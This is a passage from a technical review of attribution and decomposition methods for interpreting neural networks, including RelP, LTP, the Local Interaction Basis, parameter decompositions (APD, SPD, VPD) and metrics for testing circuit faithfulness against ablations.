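| Freeze the whole SiLU output | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Set one signal to zero | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues justify the halving with Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Once the multiplier is constant, doubling the MLP's input quadruples its output. The inputs times their derivatives then add up to twice the output, so halving restores the total. Without halving, the score of a path through ten gated MLPs would be 1,024 times too large. The halved scores add up to the exact total, but each is only half as large as the effect of removing its signal, as the last row of the table shows.

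### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues combined these rules with attribution patching in *RelP* (relevance patching, 2025). The method multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by the altered derivative instead of the ordinary one, so it takes the same number of passes as attribution patching. It freezes attention weights, normalisation denominators and the multipliers of GELU and SiLU, and halves derivatives at gated products.

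With two prompts, the guarantee of an exact total no longer applies. In the toy transformer from the third section, the stream starts at x, A adds 2x, and B adds the square of the stream. At x = 1, the stream before B is 3. If we treat the square as a product of two signals and halve its derivative, the slope through B falls from 6 to 3, and the slope of the whole output falls from 7 to 4. With a baseline of zero, the total is 4·3 = 12, which is exact. When the other prompt has x = 0.9, the estimate is 4·(−0.3) = −1.2, while the true change is −2.01 and attribution patching gives −2.1. For small changes, the altered derivative can be less accurate than the ordinary one.

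Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. They tested eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, and RelP correlated better with the real effects across the range. Attention outputs gained less than MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. This fits Nanda's finding that normalisation spoils attribution patching for large parts of the stream. A correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall with the real effects, but not whether they have the right size, so it wouldn't reveal scores that are all half as large as they should be.

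In the same study, RelP only matched integrated gradients at finding feature circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, though it needed less computation. Arora and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for RelP on this task in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked MLP neurons with each method on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average values. On 40 other pairs, they measured faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right verb form that remained. They also ablated only the selected neurons, which should remove the preference.

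With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect results on both measures. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP. The advantage held when the researchers used a zero baseline instead of a second sentence. The earlier test of connections between neurons also used RelP, and the version with stopped gradients also did better than integrated gradients.

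These tests did not include conductance, a form of integrated gradients that keeps completeness for hidden units. Of the two versions they did include, one varied the activations, and the other, used for connections, followed EAP-IG. RelP's advantage also depends on what is being scored. It was slightly better than integrated gradients for sparse-autoencoder features of MLP outputs, but not for those of the residual stream. On a benchmark of whole attention heads and MLPs, its average score tied with that of plain edge attribution patching.

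Arora and colleagues also used RelP to trace how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group didn't. *ADAG*, a later system by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the same backward pass and groups and describes neurons automatically.

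### How to divide a product

Equal halves are a convention, and any division that adds up to the whole would keep the total. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice matters. The method, LTP, starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backward through a linear version of the model. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that arrives there.

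LTP gives a share p of the credit to the content pathways, which are the values in attention and the up signals in gated MLPs. The remaining 1 − p goes to the control pathways, which are the queries, keys and gate signals. Unlike RelP, LTP therefore gives credit to the signals that form the attention pattern, using a first-order approximation of the softmax.

Jantsch and colleagues varied p on a set of factual statements. Values between 0.5 and 0.7 worked best for scoring input tokens. For attention heads and neurons, about 0.2 worked best, and results fell sharply at higher values. They use 0.5 as a compromise. Because the best division depends on what is being scored, the exact total is little help in choosing one.

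Two tests compared LTP, at p = 0.5, with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first removes the highest-scoring tokens, and the second keeps only those tokens. The measure is the average probability of the right answer in the second test minus that in the first, in percentage points. LTP scored 28.1 on factual statements, against 19.6 for the next best method, which uses the last layer's attention weights. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, the figures were 30.2 and 11.9.

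The results for components were mixed. LTP did best on factual statements, but on prompts like the one about John and Mary, ranking heads by activation size scored 92.9 and LTP scored 86.9. On 200 such prompts, LTP's scores for all 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from activation patching, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which Jantsch and colleagues attribute to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

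Because LTP includes queries and keys, its scores no longer sum exactly to the target logit. Its approximation of the softmax loses about 2.3% of the relevance per layer. At the input, the normalised gap between this sum and the target logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for the ordinary gradient times the input. LTP still needs only one forward and one backward pass. For long question-answering prompts, it took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

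Evidence also supports leaving queries and keys out. You, Zeng and colleagues, in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), compared two versions of LRP in BERT: one that freezes the attention weights, and AttnLRP, which passes relevance through the softmax. They measured how well each correlated with the effect of removing one token at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with freezing and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the gain came from freezing attention in the middle and later layers.

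You et al. suggest that the softmax rule fails when attention is spread evenly, because the local slope then poorly predicts the effect of removing a token. This doesn't contradict the results for LTP, since the models and tests differ, but it means that adding the missing pathway can make scores less accurate if the approximation is poor.

### The same function with different scores

A more basic problem with the halving rule, as You et al. show, is that its scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies, even if the result is the same. For example, with inputs 2, 3 and 4, y = x1·x2·x3 is 24 whichever two are multiplied first.

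If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the last multiplication gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the product x1·x2, which then gives 6 to each of its factors. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), x1 gets the 12 instead:

| Method | x1 = 2 | x2 = 3 | x3 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Halving, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Set one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

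This violates the axiom of implementation invariance, because both networks compute the same function. Both versions of the halving rule add up to 24, so we can't use conservation to choose between them.

You et al. checked whether the problem affects a trained network. They trained two attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights but multiplied them in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores were identical. Neither method predicted the effect of removing single pixels. The correlation with removal was close to zero for AttnLRP and −0.37 for integrated gradients, so a method can satisfy the axiom and still fail as a substitute for ablation.

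For convolutional networks, a partial answer is to rewrite equivalent networks in a standard form before scoring them, which researchers do by merging each batch normalisation with the convolution before it. You et al. note that this doesn't fix the rules for products and softmax in transformers, and they offer no remedy. For a plain product of three signals, one could divide each derivative by three, which gives the same 8, 8 and 8 as integrated gradients. In a real transformer, sums and nonlinear functions separate the multiplications, so there is usually no single product to divide this way.

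The softmax also limits the objection, because standard attention applies it between its two multiplications, so one can't simply regroup them. The experiment had to leave the softmax out. RelP avoids part of the problem by freezing the attention weights, which leaves no product to halve in attention, although it still halves in gated MLPs. If the aim is to explain how one particular network computes its answer, the scores of its hidden units can reasonably depend on how it is built. Here, only the first network has a unit for the product x1·x2.

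That defence is weaker for the inputs, which are the same in both networks. x1 and x3 play equal roles in the function, but one gets twice the score of the other because of where the brackets are. Kamath and colleagues avoid the choice for attention scores by assigning each product to a feature pair as a whole instead of dividing it between the two signals.

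## Feature directions and parameter components

The scores in a cut also depend on how one describes the values that cross it. In the small network from the first section, the a-layer holds two numbers, a1 = 2 and a2 = 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives another description of the same point:

p = (a1 + a2)/√2 ≈ 2.12 and q = (a2 − a1)/√2 ≈ −0.71

If we rewrite the formulas for the b-layer in terms of p and q, the network still gives the same output for every input, but the derivatives change:

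| | a1 | a2 | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of b1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Derivative of b2 | 2 | −1 | 0.71 | −2.12 |
| Derivative of y | 0 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Derivative of y times the value | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

The layer's total is 1.5 in both descriptions, but the individual scores differ. One neuron scores 0 and the other 1.5, while the scores of p and q are both nonzero and partly cancel. The number of connections also differs, because b1 depends on both neurons but not on q.

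We can't use ablation to choose a description, because its results also depend on the axes. Setting p to zero lowers y by 2.25 and setting q to zero raises it by 0.75, matching the scores. In the original description, ablating a1 lowers y by 0.5 even though a1's score is 0.

### The Local Interaction Basis

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for directions that each represent one feature. *The Local Interaction Basis* uses the Jacobian to choose these directions, aiming for each feature to affect only a few features in the next layer, as q affects only b2 in the table.

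The researchers first pick layers that each form a cut. In a transformer, they join the residual stream and the activations of any component running alongside it into one vector. They then work backward from the output:

1. In the final layer, subtract the average activation and rotate the axes to match the principal components. These are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them across a dataset.
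2. In the layer before, find the principal components again. Drop those along which the activations hardly vary, and rescale the others so that the variance along each is 1.
3. For every data point, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these rescaled directions. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of this matrix. It gives a new set of directions at right angles, each with a singular value that measures its overall effect on the next layer.
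5. Drop the directions with almost no effect, and multiply each of the others by its singular value, so that more influential features get larger values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each earlier layer.

Step 2 removes directions along which the activations never vary, while step 5 removes directions along which they vary without affecting the next layer. In the small network, a1 is twice a2 for every input, so step 2 leaves only one direction in the a-layer. It also leaves one in the b-layer, because b1 and b2 are always equal. If we ignore the subtraction of the average, the network becomes a chain with one feature per layer, each carrying the full 1.5. The cancellation at a1 disappears because no input changes a1 alone. But the chain can't predict the effect of setting only a1 to zero, because no input produces that state.

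The singular value decomposition in step 4 can make connections sparse. The Jacobian from the a-layer to the b-layer has four nonzero entries, but only two, 2.30 and 1.30, when the axes in both layers lie along its singular vectors. For a single data point, no other choice of axes gives sparser connections. A dataset has many different Jacobians, however, and the method has already fixed the next layer's axes when it reaches the current layer. The researchers call their choice a guess at the best basis for the whole dataset and haven't proved that it gives the sparsest connections.

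The result is an interaction graph, with features as nodes and the root-mean-square scores described earlier as edges. To measure how sparse the graph is, the researchers remove as many edges as they can, starting with the smallest, while keeping the model's performance above a threshold. They also run a clustering algorithm to look for modules, which are groups of features that interact mostly with each other.

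Computing the Jacobians is the most compute-intensive step for a transformer, because every token position can affect every later one. The researchers reduce the work by taking the gradient of a random combination of the output positions instead of each position separately. Even so, processing 500 text sequences with GPT-2 small took about 24 GPU-hours.

### Where the basis worked and where it failed

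The researchers compared the new basis with principal components alone, first on five small transformers. These were trained from different random starting weights to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier work had shown that such models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so the researchers knew what to look for.

The new basis was better than principal components at leaving out irrelevant directions. Among the first 25 features of the middle layer, 14 principal components across the five models seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 features in the new basis. Connections through attention were sparser in the new basis in all five models, but connections through the MLP were sparser in only three. The new basis's features were more likely to represent a single frequency in only one model. In a graph chosen for its clarity, the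 modules mostly matched the frequencies, but the clustering didn't reliably produce this match.

The results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The new basis needed fewer edges between every pair of layers in all five networks. In the network the researchers describe in detail, keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

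In each layer, a single feature direction separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set this feature to its average value for the correct category (animal or vehicle), the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement would be expected if the direction carries that distinction, because the intervention gives the network part of the answer. The increase supports their interpretation of the feature, although the category explains only 54% of its variance.

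The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four features tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others had no clear meaning, and principal components gave similar results. The researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. The new basis allowed slightly more removals, but the results were noisy. The new basis was consistently sparser in the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M, a model with a million weights trained on simple stories. The researchers found no evidence of modules in either graph.

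The researchers suspect that the method's main assumption is wrong for language models. A set of axes can represent only as many features as the layer has dimensions, but a model can store more if only a few are active at a time (superposition). For example, a plane can hold three features in directions 120 degrees apart, but two axes can align with at most two of them, however they are rotated or rescaled. The researchers proposed extending the method to allow more features than dimensions.

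### One direction for each word

The Jacobian lens, a technique from the paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, does use more directions than dimensions, because it gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the paper in July. The lens averages layer-to-output Jacobians:

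J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual final steps gives a ranked list of tokens. The list estimates which tokens the activation would make the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix this general tendency with how the model uses the concept in that prompt.

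Because of the averaging, the lens doesn't measure how much the output on a particular prompt depends on the activation. It also doesn't score connections or show how earlier layers produced the activation. It is a first-order estimate, and the basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

As with the averaged gradients used in pruning, effects of opposite sign can cancel across contexts. *The Local Interaction Basis* also tests layer-to-output Jacobians, but it averages squares and products of the derivatives, so a direction's effects can't cancel this way. In one of the addition models, this global version needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for the local version.

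### Dividing up the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the earlier work on the Local Interaction Basis, decomposes a network's weights rather than its activations. It treats all the weights as one long vector θ and divides it into a sum of parameter components. Each component P is a vector of the same length, so it can include parts of many weights in several layers. The method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains the components to add up to the original weights. The training also aims for each input to need as few components as possible and for each component to be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions within them.

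To find which components an input needs, APD uses the Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights. If the network has d outputs f₁ to f_d, the attribution of component P is:

A(P) = √( (1/d) · Σₒ ( Σᵢ Pᵢ · ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ )² )

The inner sum projects one row of the Jacobian onto the component. Apart from its sign, this sum is the first-order estimate of how much output o would change if the component were removed. The outer part takes the root mean square of these sums over the outputs. If the component is a single weight and the network has one output, A is the absolute value of the gradient-times-weight score.

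APD therefore inherits the problems of that score, such as cancellation between the weights in a component. A component that spans several layers can also score too high. In the earlier chain with weights 2, 0.5 and 3, a component containing all three weights scores 9, although removing it lowers the output only from 3 to 0. This overestimate matters because APD is meant to find mechanisms that span layers.

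In each training step, APD ranks the components by attribution, adds up only the top k, and runs the network again with their sum as its weights. It then adjusts the components to bring this second output closer to the original. Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One model computes a separate function for each of 100 input features using only 50 neurons. APD found components that mostly matched the individual functions. This was also true when the neurons were split between two layers, though more components then combined two functions.

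### Why ablation replaced attribution

APD was practical only for toy models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on k, which researchers wouldn't normally know in advance. Braun and colleagues also suspected that errors in the attributions made training less reliable, and mentioned saturated attention as one source of error.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in the matrix's input and adds to one direction in its output. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes about 1,500 numbers to store instead of 590,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition.

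SPD replaces both the attribution and the choice of k with a learned number g between 0 and 1, the causal importance of a subcomponent on a given input. A small network predicts g for each subcomponent. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. It can therefore scale a subcomponent with g = 0 by any number between 0 and 1, but leaves one with g = 1 unchanged. A second penalty pushes every g towards zero, so only subcomponents that are necessary for the output should keep a high value.

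Randomly ablating several subcomponents at once can reveal redundancy that a gradient does not. In the earlier example y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a = b = 1, suppose each signal comes from a different subcomponent. The gradient is zero for both, and removing either alone leaves y unchanged. But if both had g = 0, the two signals would add up to less than 1 in half of the random draws, and y would fall. Training therefore has to raise at least one g. It can set one to 1 and the other to 0, or both to 0.5, depending on the form of the second penalty.

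SPD recovered the known mechanisms in APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD struggled with. But each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so finding a mechanism that spans layers requires grouping subcomponents afterwards.

With thousands of subcomponents, randomly chosen ablations are unlikely to include the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition), which uses gradients to search for the permitted ablations that change the output most, then trains the decomposition to keep the output close to the original under them. VPD uses derivatives to find damaging ablations but measures the damage by running the network.

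Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were active at each token. Random ablation raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The decomposition had limited resistance to the adversary. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. They acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to the longer search, but argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

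### Tracing a circuit through the weights

Causal importance shows which subcomponents the output needs, but not how they affect one another. For that, VPD returns to gradients. Let a be the activation of a subcomponent, which measures how strongly the current input points in the direction it responds to. The edge from a source s to a target t is:

edge = (∂a_t/∂a_s)* · a_s · g_s

The star means the backward pass blocks the gradient at every subcomponent except the source, which leaves only the direct effect. The factor g_s removes sources that don't matter on this input. Anthropic's original attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, but here the gradient passes through the softmax, so subcomponents of the key and query matrices can have edges too.

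One of the circuits that Bushnaq and colleagues traced comes from the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The two largest positive edges into this prediction belong to different routes:

- **From "princess":** the first MLP picks up that the word is female. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to the next token, "lost", and raises the score of "her". Ablating the last subcomponent on this route changes the model's top prediction to "his".
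- **From "lost":** subcomponents in the first and third MLPs respond to the verb and promote pronouns that could follow it.

The key and query subcomponents on the first route are active on almost every token, so the model seems to use general previous-token attention rather than attention specific to gender. The graph for "The prince lost his crown" shares 95 of its subcomponents with the first graph, but not those that carry the female attribute.

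Hundreds of subcomponents are active even on a short sentence, so the researchers retrained the importance values to keep only those needed for "her". They did this once with random and adversarial ablations and once without either, then measured the probability of "her" in three ways:

| Subcomponents kept | Importance values as multipliers | Random ablation of the rest | Adversarial ablation of the rest |
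|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents lie almost entirely on the two routes above. The adversarial result shows that this small graph isn't a complete explanation, even though the six on their own predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six can produce the answer but can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. They think the same problem affects a lot of earlier work that looks for small circuits by masking everything else.

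Even the larger graph is incomplete, since four steps of adversarial search lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The researchers didn't try to explain all 150 subcomponents. They also warn that each edge reduces a nonlinear interaction to one number. That number, they say, applies only to the prompt being studied and can mislead if the softmax is saturated. The ablations in the table test which subcomponents the prediction needs, but not the size of any edge.

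## Tests against real interventions

To test a score, one can remove the connection, run the network again and compare the change in the output with the prediction. With a baseline of zero, the predicted change is the gradient-times-weight score with its sign reversed. In the small network from the first section, the four connections between the a-layer and the b-layer give these results:

| Connection removed | Predicted change in y | Real change in y |
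|---|---|---|
| a1 → b1 | −2 | −2 |
| a1 → b2 | +2 | +1.5 |
| a2 → b1 | −1 | −1 |
| a2 → b2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Three predictions are exact. The prediction for a1→b2 is a third too large because b2 switches off.

### Correlation with measured effects

Researchers often summarise such a comparison as a correlation, which here is 0.998. Both columns also rank the connections in the same order. But removing both of a1's connections together lowers y by 0.5, while the scores predict no change. A high correlation for single removals is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate for joint removals. As with RelP, it also doesn't show that the scores are the right size.

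In a large model, an ordinary correlation depends mainly on a few large effects, so it can be much higher than the rank correlation. For LTP's head scores, the ordinary correlation was 0.80 and the rank correlation was 0.39. It helps to report both, along with the average error for the strongest components.

### The choice of replacement value

The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. If the signals from a1 take their values from the run on x = 1 instead of zero, the scores correctly predict the effects of replacing either signal (−1 and +1) and the zero effect of replacing both.

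*Optimal ablation for interpretability* gives two reasons why replacing an internal value can damage a model's predictions. The replacement deletes information about the input, and it may also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. For example, the new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the model's other signals in a way that never occurred in training.

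To reduce spoofing, the paper replaces a component's value with a constant, chosen by gradient descent to do the least damage on average. Any other replacement that carries no information about the input does at least as much damage, and the excess is due to spoofing. The table compares this constant with other replacements for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, on prompts like the one about John and Mary. The contrast prompts use different names.

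| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of damage from this replacement (median) | Rank correlation with contrast-prompt effects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average value | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from a contrast prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from setting it to zero is due to spoofing. The choice of replacement also changes which components look important. The rankings from zero ablation and from patching with a contrast prompt have a rank correlation of only 0.59. A fair test of a score therefore has to use the same baseline as the score.

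### Finding the strongest components

Researchers can also check a ranking against components already known to matter. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues use 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The top ten components were all heads from this list, both for EAP-IG and for their own method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA).

The methods scored the same on their top ten heads but differed further down the rankings. Average precision, which is 1 if all 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random order, was 0.69 for SCA and 0.86 to 0.89 for the versions of edge attribution patching. Most of the gap came from ranks 15 to 50, where SCA missed heads that detect repeated words.

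The list itself comes from interventions. If those interventions missed a head that matters, a method that finds it loses points.

### Faithfulness of the remaining circuit

Many studies keep only the k highest-scoring components or connections, patch or ablate the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If m(k) is the task measure with k parts intact, then:

faithfulness = (m(k) − m(0)) / (m(all) − m(0))

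Faithfulness is 0 when every part is replaced and 1 for the intact model, but it can exceed 1 when only some parts are replaced. In the small network, keeping only the two connections into b1 gives y = 3 and a faithfulness of 2, because the two missing connections into b2 together lower the output. Ranking by absolute value instead would put a1→b1 and a1→b2 first. Keeping only those gives b1 = 2, b2 = 4 and y = 0, so the faithfulness is 0.

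The ratio is also unstable when the two runs differ little. Zhang and colleagues found this in Pythia-160M on tasks that require completing a number with a larger one. Their recovery score should run from 1 to 0, but it went above 1.5 or below −0.5 for every method, and it was just as unstable for a random order.

A faithful circuit can also leave out a working backup. In the earlier example y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a = b = 1, keeping either input preserves the whole output. Removing the circuit and leaving everything else intact tests for such a backup. If the behaviour persists, the rest of the model can produce it without the circuit.

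### Methods compared on shared tasks

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues compare methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of models and tasks. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the John and Mary prompts, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

The main measure, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A circuit that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1. A random ordering of the parts scores about 0.25, because faithfulness must rise from about 0 to 1 by the time every part is included.

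The table gives results on the validation set. The four model columns show results for whole components on the John and Mary prompts, and the last two columns show averages over all 12 combinations.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | All, components | All, connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change in signal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.46 | – |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 1.29 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 1.56 |
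| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.53 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.29 | – |
| Expected gradients | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 1.37 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 | – |
| Node or Edge Pruning (learned mask) | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 2.53 |
| DBM (learned mask) | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 2.06 | 1.48 | – |
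| MAttr (learned mask) | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.81 | 2.22 | 2.06 | 6.59 |
| Real patching, corrupted into clean | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.15 | – |
| Real patching, clean into corrupted | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.28 | – |

For components, going from 5 to 10 integration steps raised the average from 0.82 to 1.30, but going to 30 brought no further gain. About 80% of the improvement came from 5 of the 12 combinations, including the John and Mary prompts on Qwen, where 5 steps did no better than a random order. For connections, 10 steps were barely better than 5.

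Expected gradients matched ten-step integration with a tenth of the backward passes, using one randomly chosen point on the path for each prompt pair. Extra steps on each prompt seem to add little when one averages over many prompts.

Conductance scored about the same as ordinary integrated gradients with the same number of steps, so its exact total brought no clear advantage in this test. Arora and colleagues suggest that a component's activation changes fairly evenly from step to step in these models. But the two methods differed on some tasks, such as addition in Llama, where conductance scored 0.26 and integrated gradients scored 0.48.

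The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the best ones mainly about MLPs rather than attention heads. This fits the earlier finding that attribution patching works better for heads than for large parts of the residual stream.

Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of method. The study also includes separate versions of attribution patching and AtP*. Both average a CPR of 0.87 on the eight combinations where both have results, so the repairs in AtP* made almost no difference. But plain attribution patching scored far above gradient times change in signal, even though Arora and colleagues describe the two as the same method.

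### Why learned masks score higher

MAttr trains a score for every component or connection. Each training step picks a random number k and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. The model then runs, and the mask sets how much each signal is blended with its value on the contrast prompt. Training adjusts the scores to favour the right answer.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are a shifted and reweighted version of integrated gradients. Later steps compute gradients with other parts already partly replaced, so the scores can reflect how the parts work together. Learned masks also have an advantage over methods designed to estimate individual effects, because their training optimises nearly the same quantity CPR measures.

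The rows for real patching support this explanation. Their scores are the exact effects of patching each component, which take 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task to compute, but they still do worse than ten-step integrated gradients. Scores from patching clean values into a corrupted run do little better than a random order. A component that needs several others can't restore the behaviour alone, so its individual effect is a poor measure of its value in a circuit. A score can therefore have a low CPR even if it estimates individual effects well.

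A high CPR also doesn't prove that a circuit works like the whole model. MAttr's average CPR of 6.59 means that its circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the intact model does, probably because they leave out parts that reduce support for that answer. CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, since those with up to 10% of the parts account for only a tenth of the area.

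Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure they call compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count more. For components, compactness rose from 0.15 for gradient times change in signal to 0.29 with five integration steps and 0.47 with ten. MAttr also averaged 0.47, though on the test set rather than the validation set. MAttr's clear lead in CPR thus largely disappears on compactness.

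### Consistency between inputs and runs

Zhang and colleagues measured how much rewording a task's prompts changes the gradients. They computed the gradient of GPT-2 small's loss with respect to its weights for 100 prompts per task, each in five wordings. They then divided the average distance between the gradients for two wordings of the same prompt by the average distance between the gradients for different prompts. The ratio was 0.13 for a simple verb-agreement task, 0.57 for the John and Mary prompts, and 0.81 for questions about coloured objects, where rewording a prompt changed the gradient almost as much as switching to a different prompt.

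They also checked whether each weight's derivative kept its sign across the five wordings. Their measure is 1 if all five signs agree, 0.6 if four agree, and 0.375 on average for random signs. It averaged 0.62 on the John and Mary prompts. Since the weight doesn't change, the gradient-times-weight score changes sign whenever the derivative does. A signed score from one wording is therefore weak evidence about a weight's role in the task.

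SCA averages the gradients over wordings and finds directions that the prompts share within each layer's attention or MLP. A head scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and the layer's gradients agree across prompts. SCA doesn't require a contrast prompt, but effects that reverse between wordings cancel out in the signed average.

On the John and Mary prompts, SCA's average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 with 2 to 15 wordings. The standard deviation over three random seeds was at most 0.033. In tests that patched the top-ranked heads of GPT-2 small, SCA was about as good as edge attribution patching on most of 12 tasks and slightly worse on three. These results show that SCA is stable, but showing that it is more consistent than attribution patching would require varying the prompts and seeds in the same way for both.

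Learned masks can also vary between runs. Over three seeds, MAttr's average CPR for components was 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04. But for Llama on the harder science questions, the standard deviation was 0.43, and the main run scored 2.99 while the mean was 2.50.

### Removing many connections together

The dependence of an output on a whole cut is the effect of removing all its connections together. For two connections A and B, the interaction term measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

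interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

For larger groups, one can likewise subtract all the separate effects from the joint one. In the small network, this gives:

| Connections removed | Sum of predictions | Sum of real separate effects | Real joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 → b1 and a1 → b2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| a1 → b2 and a2 → b2 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
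| All four | −1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The connections leaving a1 don't interact, because they enter different units and y adds those units' outputs. The scores get the joint effect wrong only because they overestimate the effect of removing a1→b2.

The two connections into b2 do interact. Removing a2→b2 alone raises b2 and lowers y by 0.5. If a1→b2 is already gone, b2 is off, so removing a2→b2 changes nothing.

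The sum of the scores exactly predicts the effect of blocking every connection in the cut, even though one score incorrectly predicts the effect of blocking its connection alone. This is because the scores in this network add up to the output, and the output is zero when no signal crosses the cut.

Patching every signal in a cut with its value on another prompt must reproduce the output on that prompt. The scores for the cut should therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, which one can check without any extra runs. This check doesn't test how the total is divided among the connections. Conductance always passes it, apart from numerical error, even when its individual scores differ from real effects.

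Measuring every interaction is impractical because the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, and larger groups can have interactions that measuring pairs would miss.

### Interactions between layers

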